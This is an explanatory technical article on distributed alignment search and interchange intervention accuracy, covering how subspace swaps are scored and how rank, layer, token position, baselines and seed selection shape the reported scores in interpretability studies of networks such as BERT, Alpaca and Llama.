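# Interchange intervention accuracy as a function of subspace rank, layer and token position

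## How part of a hidden state is swapped, and how the swap is scored

Distributed alignment search (DAS) is a method for locating an intermediate quantity of a computation inside a neural network. A researcher writes down a simple algorithm that could account for the network's behaviour, picks a quantity that the algorithm computes before reaching its answer, and trains a search for the part of the network's internal activity that plays the same role. To test a candidate, the researcher copies that part from a run on one input into a run on another and checks whether the output matches the algorithm's prediction. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of these tests in which the output matches.

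Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced DAS in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. DAS is a method in mechanistic interpretability, the study of which algorithms trained networks carry out. It is based on causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model counts as a faithful simplification of a complicated one. Researchers have since taken DAS from networks with 16 neurons per layer to language models with billions of parameters. IIA depends heavily on how large a part of the hidden state they swap and where in the network they swap it, so an IIA of 0.7 reported without these details can be either strong or meaningless.

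### Hidden states, sites and variables

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes the sequence through a stack of layers. Each layer produces one vector of numbers for each token position, and that vector is a hidden state. Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model that features in much of the early work, has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so a prompt of 80 tokens produces 2,560 of them. In a transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, a layer adds its result to the vector it received instead of replacing it. The running sum at a position is the residual stream. It is the usual place for a swap, because whatever earlier layers have computed at a position reaches the later layers through it. One layer at one token position makes a site. (A plain feed-forward network has no token positions, and there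 a site is just a layer.)

The variables in the algorithm are called high-level variables. *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), uses the carry in two-digit addition as an example. The carry is 1 in 17 + 25 = 42 and 0 in 30 + 47 = 77. If the carry in the first sum is forced to 0 and nothing else is changed, the algorithm outputs 32. If a language model also stores a carry, then copying the right part of its hidden state from the run on 30 + 47 into the run on 17 + 25 should make the model output 32 as well. Leaving the run unchanged would give 42 instead, and copying over the other sum's answer would give 77.

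This copying is called an interchange intervention. Many papers call it activation patching, a broader term that also covers edits that use noise or zeros. The base is the input whose run the researcher edits, and the source is the input that supplies the replacement values.

### The swap as a formula

The aim is to move one variable, but copying a whole hidden state moves everything it contains. Earlier work therefore copied only chosen groups of neurons, which are individual coordinates of the vector. However, a network can spread a variable over many neurons, with each neuron contributing to several variables. To handle this, DAS swaps a linear subspace, which can lie at any angle to the coordinate axes.

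Let h_base and h_source be the two hidden states at the chosen site, each with d numbers. Choose k directions of unit length, all perpendicular to one another, and make them the columns of a matrix Q. The matrix P = QQᵀ then projects any vector onto the subspace that these directions span, and the swap is

h_new = h_base + P(h_source − h_base)

The formula subtracts the base state from the source state, keeps the part of the difference that lies inside the subspace, and adds that part to the base state. The new state has the source's value along every direction inside the subspace and keeps the base's value along every perpendicular direction. The rank of the swap is k. At k = d the formula copies the entire source state, and at k = 0 it changes nothing.

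Geiger and colleagues describe the same operation as a rotation. They multiply both states by an orthogonal matrix, overwrite k coordinates of the rotated base state with those of the rotated source state, and rotate back. The projection form, used in *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026), makes it easier to see that DAS identifies a subspace but not individual axes within it, because rotating the k directions within the subspace leaves P unchanged. An algorithm with two variables gets two perpendicular subspaces, each with its own source input, so that one swap cannot overwrite the other.

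### Two neurons, worked through

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the idea with a network small enough to check by hand. It computes the logical conjunction of two inputs, p and q, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Its two hidden neurons hold the input vector turned by 20 degrees:

h₁ = p cos 20° − q sin 20°

h₂ = p sin 20° + q cos 20°

The output is h₁ + h₂ − 1.8, and a positive output counts as "true".

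| Input (p, q) | h₁ | h₂ | Output | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.00 | 0.00 | −1.80 | false |
| (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | false |
| (1, 0) | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 | false |
| (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |

The network makes no mistakes. The hypothesised algorithm stores p in one variable and q in another, and outputs "true" if both are true. Does the first neuron hold p?

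In this example, the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). Giving the algorithm's first variable its source value makes both variables true, so the algorithm outputs "true". Giving the network's first neuron its source value produces 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which counts as "false". The two outputs differ, so the swap fails, even though the network solves the task perfectly.

We now swap along the axis 20 degrees from the first neuron, the direction (0.94, 0.34). The difference between the two hidden states is also (0.94, 0.34), so all of it lies along this axis and the new state is (0.60, 1.28). The output is 0.60 + 1.28 − 1.8 = 0.08, or "true", as the algorithm predicts.

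With that pair the rotated swap happens to reproduce the whole source state, because the two inputs differ only in p. A harder case has (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source. The algorithm again predicts "true", because it takes p from the source and q from the base. Copying the whole state fails because it gives the source's own output, −0.52. The rotated swap copies only the part of the difference that belongs to p, which again gives (0.60, 1.28), and it succeeds.

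The network has sixteen ordered pairs of base and source inputs. Swapping along the rotated axis gives the algorithm's output on all sixteen, an IIA of 1. Swapping the first neuron gives it on fifteen, an IIA of 0.94, and fails only on the pair (0, 1) with (1, 1). So a swap along the wrong axis can score almost perfectly, at least when the outputs are as coarse as "true" and "false".

### Training the subspace and counting successes

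Here the correct angle can be read off the weights. In a real network it has to come from a search, which DAS carries out by gradient descent. The researcher first fixes the algorithm, the variable, the site and the rank, then samples pairs of base and source. For each pair the algorithm supplies a target y\*, its output on the base input when the variable takes the source's value. The network runs on the source up to the site, runs on the base up to the same site, receives the swapped state there, and finishes. Training adjusts Q to minimise

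loss(Q) = − Σ log p(y\* | base run continued from h_new)

where the sum runs over the training pairs and p is the probability that the network assigns to the target. Nothing else moves: the network's weights stay frozen, and so does the algorithm. Recent work such as *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) keeps to this recipe.

After training, IIA counts successes over a set of N pairs:

IIA = (number of pairs on which the edited network outputs y\*) / N

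Geiger and colleagues define interchange intervention accuracy over every combination of base and source inputs. With realistic inputs, that set is too large to test in full, so the reported accuracy is an estimate from a sample.

Training maximizes the log probability of the correct output instead of IIA, because IIA scores each pair as either right or wrong and so provides no useful gradient. The log probability keeps improving after the output is already correct. Two subspaces with the same IIA can therefore change the output probabilities by very different amounts, and the training loss is lower for the one that makes the correct output more likely.

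### What a score has to beat

An IIA means little unless the reader knows what trivial edits would score on the same pairs. In the conjunction network, an edit that does nothing scores 0.75, because the swap often leaves the correct answer unchanged and the unedited base run already agrees with the algorithm on twelve of the sixteen pairs. Always outputting "false" would also score 0.75, and so would copying the whole state. The first neuron's 0.94 is less impressive against this baseline.

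The floor depends on how the researcher samples pairs and judges the output. In the addition task of Mueller and colleagues, a randomly chosen source changes the predicted answer only half the time. For RAVEL, a set of prompts about the country, continent and language of cities, they balance the pairs so that only half of the swaps should change the output. An edit that does nothing therefore scores about 0.5 on prompts the model already answers correctly. Tanyel and Ayvaz count a success when the edited network ranks the source's answer above the base's, which compares only two options. A score that requires the target to be the most likely token in the vocabulary has a much lower floor on pairs where the answer should change.

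The majority label sets another baseline. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) instructed Alpaca to say yes only if an amount of money lies between two given prices. Always giving the more frequent answer scores 66% on this task. A subspace that pushes every edited run towards that answer, whatever the source, would get the same score without representing any variable.

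A random subspace of the same rank gives a floor that takes the geometry of the swap into account. When Wu and colleagues replaced their learned rotation with a random one, IIA at layer 10, token position 75 fell from 0.83 to 0.53 for the hypothesis that Alpaca checks the lower and the upper price separately. Averaged over all subspaces of rank k, the projection P equals k/d times the identity, so on average the swap moves the base state only the fraction k/d of the way towards the source. The subspaces that Wu and colleagues found took up roughly 5 to 10% of the dimensions. A random subspace of that size will seldom move the state far enough to flip an answer, so its score ends up close to that of making no swap.

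This also explains why different hypotheses about the same model and task have different floors. Wu and colleagues tested four:

| Hypothesised variable in Alpaca | Random-rotation baseline | Highest IIA | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the amount above the lower price? | about 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| The checks against the lower and the upper price | about 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.36 |
| The mid-point between the two prices | about 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
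| The pair of prices as one unit | about 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.12 |

Swapping the mid-point or the pair of prices should flip the answer less often than swapping a yes-or-no check, so an edit that changes nothing is right more often in those two cases. The strongest hypothesis gains four times as much over its own baseline as the weakest does, although their raw scores are 0.90 and 0.70. The gains are somewhat inflated for all four hypotheses, because each "highest IIA" is a maximum over many sites and each baseline is a typical value.

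The drop from 0.83 with the learned subspace to 0.53 with a random one shows that training captures something a random choice would miss. It does not show whether the network uses the learned subspace, which was fitted to the targets over thousands of training steps, while the random one was not fitted at all. A stricter control is to train a subspace in the same way on a network with randomly initialised weights, which has learned nothing.

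Another baseline is to copy the whole state at the same site. Tanyel and Ayvaz argue that this should be the standard baseline, because it involves no training and transfers exactly what the network computed there. For accuracy scores, it is informative only when the pairs can show that it copies too much. On RAVEL, where a good swap must change one attribute of a city and leave the others alone, copying the whole state averages between 45 and 53% across layers in the results of Mueller and colleagues, about the same as doing nothing. Where the target is the source's own answer, copying everything is the ideal edit, so a DAS score that only matches it is no evidence that the subspace has isolated a variable.

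### The network's own accuracy as an upper limit

Even if a swap transfers the variable perfectly, the network will still make its usual mistakes in turning that variable into an output, so IIA should level off near the network's accuracy on the unedited task. For Alpaca on the price task, that accuracy is 0.85. Wu and colleagues colour their maps of IIA on a scale from the random-rotation baseline to this value.

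Two of the four hypotheses nevertheless exceed it, with 0.90 and 0.86. Wu and colleagues suggest that a swap sometimes puts the model "in a better state". This could happen if the model misjudges a borderline amount in the base input and the source supplies a clear-cut value of the same variable. They also note that IIA can reach 100% in a model that makes errors, if the high-level algorithm makes the same errors.

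Later work suggests that the training objective is a second cause. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, found that linear alignments sometimes scored above the network's own accuracy, which they took as a sign that the alignment may itself learn the task. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured the effect in fourteen language models, at the last hidden state before the output. Copying the whole state there exactly reproduces the network's output on the source input, so the copy has the same accuracy as the network. The median accuracy of this copy ranged from 0.93 to 0.97 across models. A single direction trained by DAS with the usual loss reached 0.96 to 1.00. When they instead trained the direction to match the size of the network's own effect, with everything else unchanged, the median fell to between 0.86 and 0.94. Part of the state cannot contain more of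 the variable than the whole state does, so the extra accuracy comes from the usual loss, which keeps rewarding a stronger push towards the target. It is impossible to tell from the IIA alone whether this loss or the cleaner source values raised Alpaca's score to 0.90.

Wu and colleagues also restricted the test to inputs that Alpaca gets wrong. Task accuracy on these is 0 by construction, yet the highest IIA was 0.71. They infer that the model runs the same mechanism on these inputs and narrowly misses the right answer. Comparing 0.71 with 0 overstates the result, because on a yes-or-no task the model's original wrong answer counts as a match whenever the swap should flip the correct answer. If about half of the swaps should do so, an edit that does nothing scores about 0.5 on these inputs, and the gain over that baseline is closer to 0.2. On inputs that Alpaca gets right, the highest IIA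 was 0.88, barely above the 0.86 for all inputs.

Mueller and colleagues avoid the problem by discarding every pair in which the model answers the base or the source incorrectly, which raises the upper limit to 1. The score then describes only problems that the model can solve. Gemma-2 2B answers 65% of their addition problems correctly, so the filter removes at least a third of the data for that model.

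### Training pairs, unseen pairs and the best of several seeds

Papers use "IIA" for three quantities. Training IIA is the success rate on the pairs used to train the subspace. Held-out IIA is the success rate on other pairs. Best-seed IIA is the highest rate, on either set of pairs, among several training runs that started from different random subspaces. Geiger and colleagues report the best of three seeds on training data in their main tables.

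How much training IIA overstates accuracy on unseen examples depends on how many free parameters the search has relative to the number of training examples. Choosing a subspace of rank k in d dimensions means setting k(d − k) free parameters. In the smallest experiment of Geiger and colleagues, a rank-8 subspace of 16 neurons has 64 free parameters, far too few to memorise the 640,000 training pairs. They also studied BERT, an older language model, on a task of judging whether one sentence entails another. In that experiment, a rank-64 subspace of the 768-dimensional hidden state has 45,056 free parameters and there are only 10,000 to 24,000 training examples, so a perfect training score is less trustworthy. Their appendix also plots accuracy on unseen examples by epoch, and Sutter and colleagues define IIA on a held-out test set.

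"Held-out" is a loose term. If a researcher forms all the pairs before splitting them, the same sentence can appear in both a training pair and a test pair. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) divides the examples into training, validation and test sets first and forms pairs only within each set. A more demanding test changes the inputs themselves. Wu and colleagues trained an alignment on one price bracket, 5.49 to 8.49 dollars, and tested it on another, 2.51 to 5.51. The highest IIA remained high, at 0.94 and 0.95. But on a task about people's names, Sutter and colleagues found that alignments trained with one set of names scored poorly on a disjoint set. Testing on unseen pairs protects against memorised examples but not against the influence of the training objective. In the study by Tanyel and Ayvaz, the DAS directions that outscored the network's own accuracy did so on test pairs.

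Reporting the best seed is reasonable to a point, because DAS is used to test whether a suitable subspace exists. The search can get stuck in a poor local optimum, so a failed run is better evidence about the optimiser than about the network. But the maximum over noisy runs is biased upwards. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of three runs lies on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten 1.54. Two papers that use different numbers of seeds will therefore differ on average in their best scores, even if they are otherwise identical. And if the researcher picks the seed by its test score, the test pairs no longer count as unseen. Sutter and colleagues report both the maximum and the mean over ten seeds, so readers can see how reliably the search succeeds.

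Picking the best layer has the same effect, and it can reverse a ranking. In one multiple-choice task from Mueller and colleagues, where the variable is the answer itself, DAS on Gemma-2 scores 95% averaged over layers, while copying the whole hidden state, which isolates no part of it, scores 61%. At each method's best layer, DAS scores 97% and copying the whole hidden state scores 100%.

### What a sweep varies

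In plain DAS, gradient descent learns only the orientation of the subspace. The researcher fixes the rank, layer and token position beforehand, so a sweep over these settings needs a separate training run for each combination, and each run yields its own IIA. Wu and colleagues swept seven of Alpaca's 32 layers and every token from the first digit of the amount to the end of the prompt. They also included the token just before that digit as a control, because no variable should appear there.

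A thorough sweep over the rank k takes many runs, because a hidden state with 1,024 dimensions allows 1,024 values of k. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) still lists the manual search over k as a requirement of standard DAS. Most researchers try a handful of values, as *Beyond the Readout* does with 16, 22 and 32, or use a variant of DAS that learns the subspace's rank along with its orientation. A rank curve plots IIA against rank at a fixed site, and a site map plots IIA over layers and token positions at a fixed or learned rank.

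## What the rank of the subspace does to the score

As the rank of the subspace increases, interchange intervention accuracy typically rises, then stays level over a range of ranks, and sometimes falls near the full width of the hidden state. A site with four dimensions is enough to show what causes each part of this curve.

### A toy site with four dimensions

One direction of the toy site encodes a binary variable A, and a perpendicular direction encodes a binary variable B. The remaining two directions have no effect on later computation. The output gives both variables, for example "A is 1 and B is 0". The researcher wants to swap only A, so the correct output after a swap combines the source's A with the base's B. Base and source are independent, and all values are equally common.

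| Rank k | Best subspace of that rank | Output after the swap | IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | base's A, base's B | 50% |
| 1 | A's direction | source's A, base's B | 100% |
| 2 | A's direction and one inert direction | source's A, base's B | 100% |
| 3 | A's direction and both inert directions | source's A, base's B | 100% |
| 4 | the whole state | source's A, source's B | 50% |

With no swap, the output is right only when the two inputs agree on A. A full-rank swap also moves B, so the output is right only when they agree on B. If A takes up p of the d dimensions and everything else the output depends on takes up q, the best possible score stays at its maximum from rank k = p to k = d − q, because the extra dimensions can be ones that don't affect the output.

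The left edge of this plateau is the minimum rank of the variable. The right edge depends as much on the test as on the network. If the output depended only on A, or if every source had the same value of B as its base, the score at k = 4 would be 100% and the curve would never fall.

In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) swapped subspaces of 32, 128, 512 and 2,048 dimensions in Llama-2 7B, whose hidden states have 4,096 dimensions. They made the swaps at the last token of a name, such as a city's. Their Cause score is the share of swaps that change the chosen attribute to the source's value, and their Iso score is the share that leave a different attribute unchanged. As the rank grew, Cause generally rose and Iso fell. The average of the two was highest at 512 or 2,048 dimensions for most attributes.

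The rank at which the score begins to fall also depends on the training pairs. Huang and colleagues trained plain DAS only on pairs in which the chosen attribute should change, so training did not penalize including other attributes in the subspace. When they added pairs in which the output should stay the same, Iso on unseen cities rose from 51 to 90% and Cause dropped from 73 to 57%. This version did well with a subspace of about 4% of the dimensions.

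Mueller and colleagues later found that accuracy also falls at full rank in other tasks. For multiple-choice questions, their hypothesised algorithm first computes the position of the right answer and then fetches the letter at that position. Replacing the base's position with the source's should therefore produce the letter that the base has at the source's position. On Gemma-2 2B, averaged over layers, copying the whole state produces this letter in 44% of cases and DAS in 77%. They attribute the difference to the two variables sharing the same hidden state. On the smaller Qwen-2.5 0.5B, copying the whole state averages 49% but reaches 99% at the best layer, presumably one where the model has computed the position but not yet fetched the letter.

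### How many dimensions a variable takes up

A variable with n values needs at most n − 1 dimensions if each value has one fixed point in the hidden space and other variables vary in perpendicular directions. Two points lie on a line, three lie in a plane, and so on, so a yes-or-no variable needs one dimension and a month of the year needs at most eleven. Fewer are enough if the points have a simpler arrangement, such as prices that lie along a single line. A variable can need more than n − 1 dimensions if the model represents the same value differently in different contexts and later layers use those differences.

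A circular variable needs two dimensions. Suppose a network places the months around a circle, with December at 0 degrees, January at 30 and March at 90. Each month then has two coordinates, the cosine and the sine of its angle. Copying both from the source to the base changes the base's month to the source's. Copying only the cosine fails, because January and November have the same cosine. With December as the source and March as the base, it would produce the point (1, 1), which lies at 45 degrees, halfway between January and February.

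A variable whose values form a curve inside a plane still counts as linearly encoded, because "linear" refers to the subspace that DAS swaps, and a plane is a linear subspace. The shape of the curve doesn't matter, because the swap copies both coordinates.

Language models can use several circles to represent one variable. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. They found that the model adds 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers and only later converts 14 into February. Around layer 18, it represents the sum on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. A circle with period 10 returns to its starting point every ten numbers. The circle with period 2 needs only one dimension, because it separates odd from even numbers, and the other five need two each. The six circles therefore need 11 dimensions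 in total for sums between 2 and 200, far below the 198 that the n − 1 rule allows.

For such a variable, accuracy should rise in steps as the rank increases. A subspace containing only the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 would transfer the last digit of the sum, but not the information needed to distinguish 6 from 16 or 26.

### The hierarchical equality experiment

Geiger and colleagues varied the rank in the paper that introduced DAS. Their network receives four objects, w, x, y and z, and must answer "true" if w = x and y = z are both true or both false. The inputs (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are therefore true, and (A, B, C, C) is false. Each object is a random vector. The network has three hidden layers with ReLU activations, which set negative values to zero, and a linear readout that turns the last hidden layer into scores for "true" and "false". It answered every test input correctly,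 including inputs with objects it had never seen.

The experiments tested three hypotheses about the intermediate variables: that the network computes both equalities, that it computes only the left one, and that it stores the identity of the first object and computes the rest in the final step.

| Neurons per layer | Dimensions per variable | Both equalities, layer 1 | Both equalities, layer 2 | Both equalities, layer 3 | Left equality, layer 1 | First object, layer 1 |
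|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 2 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| 32 | 2 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| 32 | 4 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| 32 | 16 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.49 |

These scores are on training pairs, and each is the best of three seeds. The sizes in the caption are dimensions per variable, so with two variables a size of 8 means two subspaces of 8 dimensions, which together fill all 16. The perfect score at that size means the first layer splits completely into two halves, one for each equality. The score does not fall at the right-hand end because the output depends on nothing else that the intervention could disrupt.

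At layer 1 the scores rise with rank, even though each equality variable is binary. This is probably because unequal pairs don't all produce the same activations there. A first-layer neuron can respond to how much one object exceeds the other in some respect. All such neurons are inactive when the objects are equal, but when the objects are unequal, which neurons are active depends on the objects. A single direction can capture the total activity but miss some of the pattern across neurons.

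The table also suggests that the search does not always find the best subspace. With 16 neurons and 8 dimensions per variable, the pair of subspaces scores 1.00 on a mixture of swaps, some of which move only one equality. The left-hand subspace must therefore be nearly perfect on its own, but the separate search for the left equality, at the same layer and rank, reached only 0.90. If both columns describe the same network, DAS missed a solution that was ten points better. A measured rank curve shows the accuracy the search reached at each rank, and higher accuracy may be possible.

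### Why no rank works at the last hidden layer

At layer 3 the score stays close to 0.50 at every rank, which is what an unedited run would score. No linear swap at this layer could have succeeded, however the equalities are encoded, so the flat score is not evidence that they are encoded nonlinearly. This follows from a short argument that is not in the paper by Geiger and colleagues, who do not explain the flat score.

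The argument depends on layer 3 being the last hidden layer. One of the equations numbers the layers backwards, but the readout acts directly on the last of the three, so treating layer 3 as the last is the only consistent reading.

Let w be the difference between the readout weights for "true" and "false", and c the difference between their biases. The network answers "true" when w·h + c is positive. Inserting the swapped state gives

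w·h_new + c = w·P h_source + [w·(I − P) h_base + c] = S(source) + T(base)

where I is the identity matrix. The first term depends only on the source and the second only on the base. To swap the left equality, the network must answer "true" exactly when the source's left pair and the base's right pair are both equal or both unequal.

Take one source whose left pair is equal, s₁, and one whose left pair is unequal, s₀. Take also one base whose right pair is equal, b₁, and one whose right pair is unequal, b₀. The four swaps require

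S(s₁) + T(b₁) > 0 and S(s₀) + T(b₀) > 0

S(s₁) + T(b₀) < 0 and S(s₀) + T(b₁) < 0

Adding the two conditions in the first line gives S(s₁) + S(s₀) + T(b₁) + T(b₀) > 0. Adding those in the second line gives the same sum but requires it to be negative, so at most three of the four swaps can be right. This holds for every choice of two sources and two bases, so with balanced, independently drawn inputs IIA cannot exceed 75%, whatever the rank of the matrix P. If both equalities come from sources, the same argument applies to the two sources.

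The measured accuracy of 0.50 is lower still. By the last layer, the network needs to keep only its final answer, which is whether the source's two pairs are alike. On balanced data, that answer carries no information about the left pair alone, so copying it is no better than guessing.

Even if the left equality had its own direction in layer 3, the curve would remain flat, because no later computation combines it with the right equality. A flat rank curve can therefore mean that the site is too late in the network, and not necessarily that the variable is encoded nonlinearly. This argument does not cover the nonlinear alignment maps that Sutter and colleagues later fitted to this task, since those maps do not split the new state into a source term and a base term.

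It does not explain layer 2 either. The swapped state there still passes through another ReLU layer, which could in principle combine the two equalities. The scores of 0.51 to 0.67 do not show whether the network has already begun to merge the equalities or stores them in a form that a rotation cannot separate.

### A perfect score for the wrong variable

In Geiger and colleagues' second experiment, DAS succeeded at every rank they tried, but the subspace held something other than the hypothesised variable. They fine-tuned BERT on pairs of sentences that differ in one word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails the same sentence with "car", because a taxi is a car. Negation reverses the direction, so "not playing sitars" does not entail "not playing instruments". The hypothesised algorithm has one yes-or-no variable for negation and another for whether the first word entails the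 second. They made the swaps at a special token at the start of the input, which BERT uses for its final classification.

| Dimensions per variable | Negation and word entailment, layer 7 | Negation and word entailment, layer 9 | Negation and word entailment, layer 11 | Word entailment alone, layer 9 | Identity of one word, layer 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
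| 128 | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| 256 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

For word entailment alone, accuracy at layer 9 is 1.00 at every rank tested. To see what the subspace contained, the researchers froze it and trained a second rotation inside it, with half as many dimensions, to swap the identity of one of the two words. This scored 0.97 to 0.98. They concluded that the subspace was a "data structure" containing two word identities and did not encode the relation between the words.

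Copying both words also copies the information needed to compute their relation, and BERT has three layers after layer 9 in which to compute it, so the swap passes the entailment test. The same check on the equality network gave 0.50 to 0.51. That network's first layer appears to store whether objects are equal, but not the objects themselves.

The second rotation was also scored only on a two-way label. A score of 0.97 shows that half of the subspace acts like a replacement word when combined with the base's other word, but not that every word has its own representation.

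Geiger and colleagues did not test ranks below 64, where the results could have given an earlier warning. A stored yes-or-no relation should fit into one or a few dimensions, while the identities of many words should need more, so the two readings predict different accuracy curves in that range.

The BERT results also suggest that the search was imperfect. A direct search for word identity at rank 64 scored 0.94, but the 64-dimensional half of the 128-dimensional entailment subspace scored 0.97 on the same task. At layer 11, the score for both variables fell from 0.92 to 0.86 when the size rose from 128 to 256 dimensions each, which together take up 512 of BERT's 768 dimensions. The larger subspaces may have begun to disturb other information, as in the toy example, or the search for them may have worked less well.

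### Learning the width with a mask

Wu and colleagues replaced the sweep over ranks with a width that training adjusts, in a variant called Boundless DAS. It rotates the hidden state as before and numbers the rotated coordinates from 1 to d. Each variable receives a window of neighbouring coordinates between two boundaries, b₀ and b₁. The mask for coordinate i is

m_i = sigmoid((i − b₀)/β) × sigmoid((b₁ − i)/β)

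The sigmoid function rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so the mask is close to 1 well inside the window and close to 0 far outside it. The new value of each rotated coordinate is (1 − m_i) times the base's value plus m_i times the source's value. Because the mask changes smoothly, gradient descent can move the window's boundaries while it learns the rotation. Wu and colleagues lower the temperature β from 50 to 0.1 during training, which sharpens the mask's edges, and round the mask to 0 or 1 for the final test.

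Wu and colleagues compared runs in which the window kept some width with runs in which it closed completely. In the successful runs, the window shrank to between 5 and 10% of the hidden state while interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) stayed stable. In Alpaca this is roughly 200 to 400 dimensions for a yes-or-no variable. This is only an upper bound on the minimum rank, because the result shows that this many dimensions are enough but not that a variable "only needs" this many, as Wu and colleagues write.

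The main reason is that the loss rewards the correct output but has no term that favors a narrow window. Training removes dimensions from the window when swapping them makes the output worse. At sites with no useful subspace, the window closes, perhaps because any swap there only adds noise. Swapping an inert dimension, like those in the toy example, does no damage, so training has no reason to remove it. A wide window can therefore include inert dimensions and does not prove success.

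The high starting temperature also biases training against narrow windows. At β = 50, the mask of a window one coordinate wide is about 0.25 at its centre, so even a perfectly placed direction would transfer only about a quarter of the difference between base and source. A wide window transfers more at this temperature. By the time the edges are sharp, training may have settled on a solution that spreads the variable over many coordinates.

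### Rank choices in recent work

Studies since 2025 often use much smaller subspaces. Tanyel and Ayvaz used single directions, and Feucht and colleagues tried every rank from 1 to 8 for months and weekdays and from 1 to 16 for hours and ordinary addition. Eight dimensions are 0.2% of Llama-3.1-8B's 4,096-dimensional hidden state. Feucht and colleagues searched for the input (such as August), the offset (six months) and the result, before and after the main computation of each of the 32 layers. If they ran every combination, they did about 9,200 training runs.

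The table gives the rank with the highest test IIA at layer 18, where the model carries out the addition.

| Task | Input | Offset | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months (ranks 1–8) | 93.4% at k = 8 | 97.5% at k = 8 | 85.2% at k = 8 |
| Weekdays (ranks 1–8) | 98.7% at k = 8 | 98.5% at k = 8 | 98.3% at k = 8 |
| Hours (ranks 1–16) | 94.0% at k = 16 | 95.6% at k = 14 | 94.3% at k = 16 |
| Addition (ranks 1–16) | 61.7% at k = 16 | 63.8% at k = 15 | 96.6% at k = 16 |

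Ten of the twelve best ranks are the largest that Feucht and colleagues tried. In those cases, accuracy may still have been rising with rank, or it may have levelled off earlier, with small random differences determining which rank scored highest. With 512 test pairs, a score near 95% has a standard error of about one percentage point. The best ranks are therefore not minimum ranks or clear optima.

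The largest rank tested matters most when interpreting the low scores. Feucht and colleagues went beyond 8 dimensions only for tasks in which no score had passed 90%. The months task already had a score above 90%, so its 85.2% result at this site comes from a subspace of 8 dimensions. That may be too few, because the model holds the sum here before converting it to a month, and the sum can be as high as 36. Feucht and colleagues suggest that in the addition task the model has already partly fused the two numbers, which would explain why DAS changes either one in only about 60% of cases. But each number has 100 possible values, so a subspace larger than 16 dimensions might also raise the score.

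These small subspaces get their high scores on a narrow set of inputs. Llama answers 70 of the 98 weekday prompts correctly, and all training and test pairs combine these 70. Seventy hidden states differ along at most 69 directions, and 8 dimensions are a far larger share of 69 than of the hidden state's 4,096. Swaps between tasks give stronger evidence for the subspaces. Feucht and colleagues merged the subspaces for the results of addition and of the months task, and copied this part of the state from a run on "6+8=" into month questions. The model then answered "February" about as reliably as it answers unedited month questions.

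The choice of rank can also affect later steps of an analysis. Feucht and colleagues used the result subspaces to identify the neurons that perform the addition, counting a neuron if more than 40% of the length of its output vector lay inside the subspace. They found 16 neurons for months and 15 for weekdays using 8-dimensional subspaces, and 26 for hours and 28 for addition using 16-dimensional ones. Hours and addition may use more neurons because they involve larger numbers, but doubling the dimensions of a subspace also lets more output vectors pass the 40% threshold. Separating the two effects would require a comparison at equal rank.

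Mueller and colleagues found that DAS reached only 65% for the carry in two-digit addition on Llama-3.1 8B at its best layer. They suggest that the model may have no carry variable or may encode it nonlinearly. But they note that they did not search exhaustively over the settings of any method in their benchmark. Without a full rank curve, a poorly chosen rank could also explain the low score.

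## What the score shows across layers and token positions

A search can also score low because the researcher made the swap at the wrong site. Many studies therefore repeat the search at many sites and plot the scores on a site map, with one row per layer and one column per token position. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026), which examines how a small language model learns sentence structure, searches for a single direction at six token positions in each of 12 layers, so one full map takes 72 searches.

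### How a variable reaches the last token

In each layer of a transformer, attention adds information from earlier positions to the hidden state at a position, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) adds the result of a computation on that state alone. Information never moves to an earlier position, and information already at a position tends to stay in that position's residual stream.

A hypothetical six-layer model answers "What day is two days after Monday?" at the last token of the prompt. The offset, two, reaches that token by layer 3. Attention in layer 4 copies the day to that token, and the MLP in layer 5 adds the offset to the day. Swapping the day should produce the source's day plus the base's offset, and swapping the answer should produce the source's answer. The results below use the best possible subspace at each site.

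| Swap made after | Day, at the token "Monday" | Day, at the last token | Answer, at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers 1 to 3 | succeeds | fails | fails |
| Layer 4 | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Layers 5 and 6 | fails | fails | succeeds |

When interchange intervention accuracy for the day is plotted by layer and token position, it is high first at the day's own token and then, from layer 4, at the last token. Accuracy stays at its minimum at the tokens in between, because attention copies the day directly to the last token. Accuracy at the last token falls once the MLP has combined the day with the offset.

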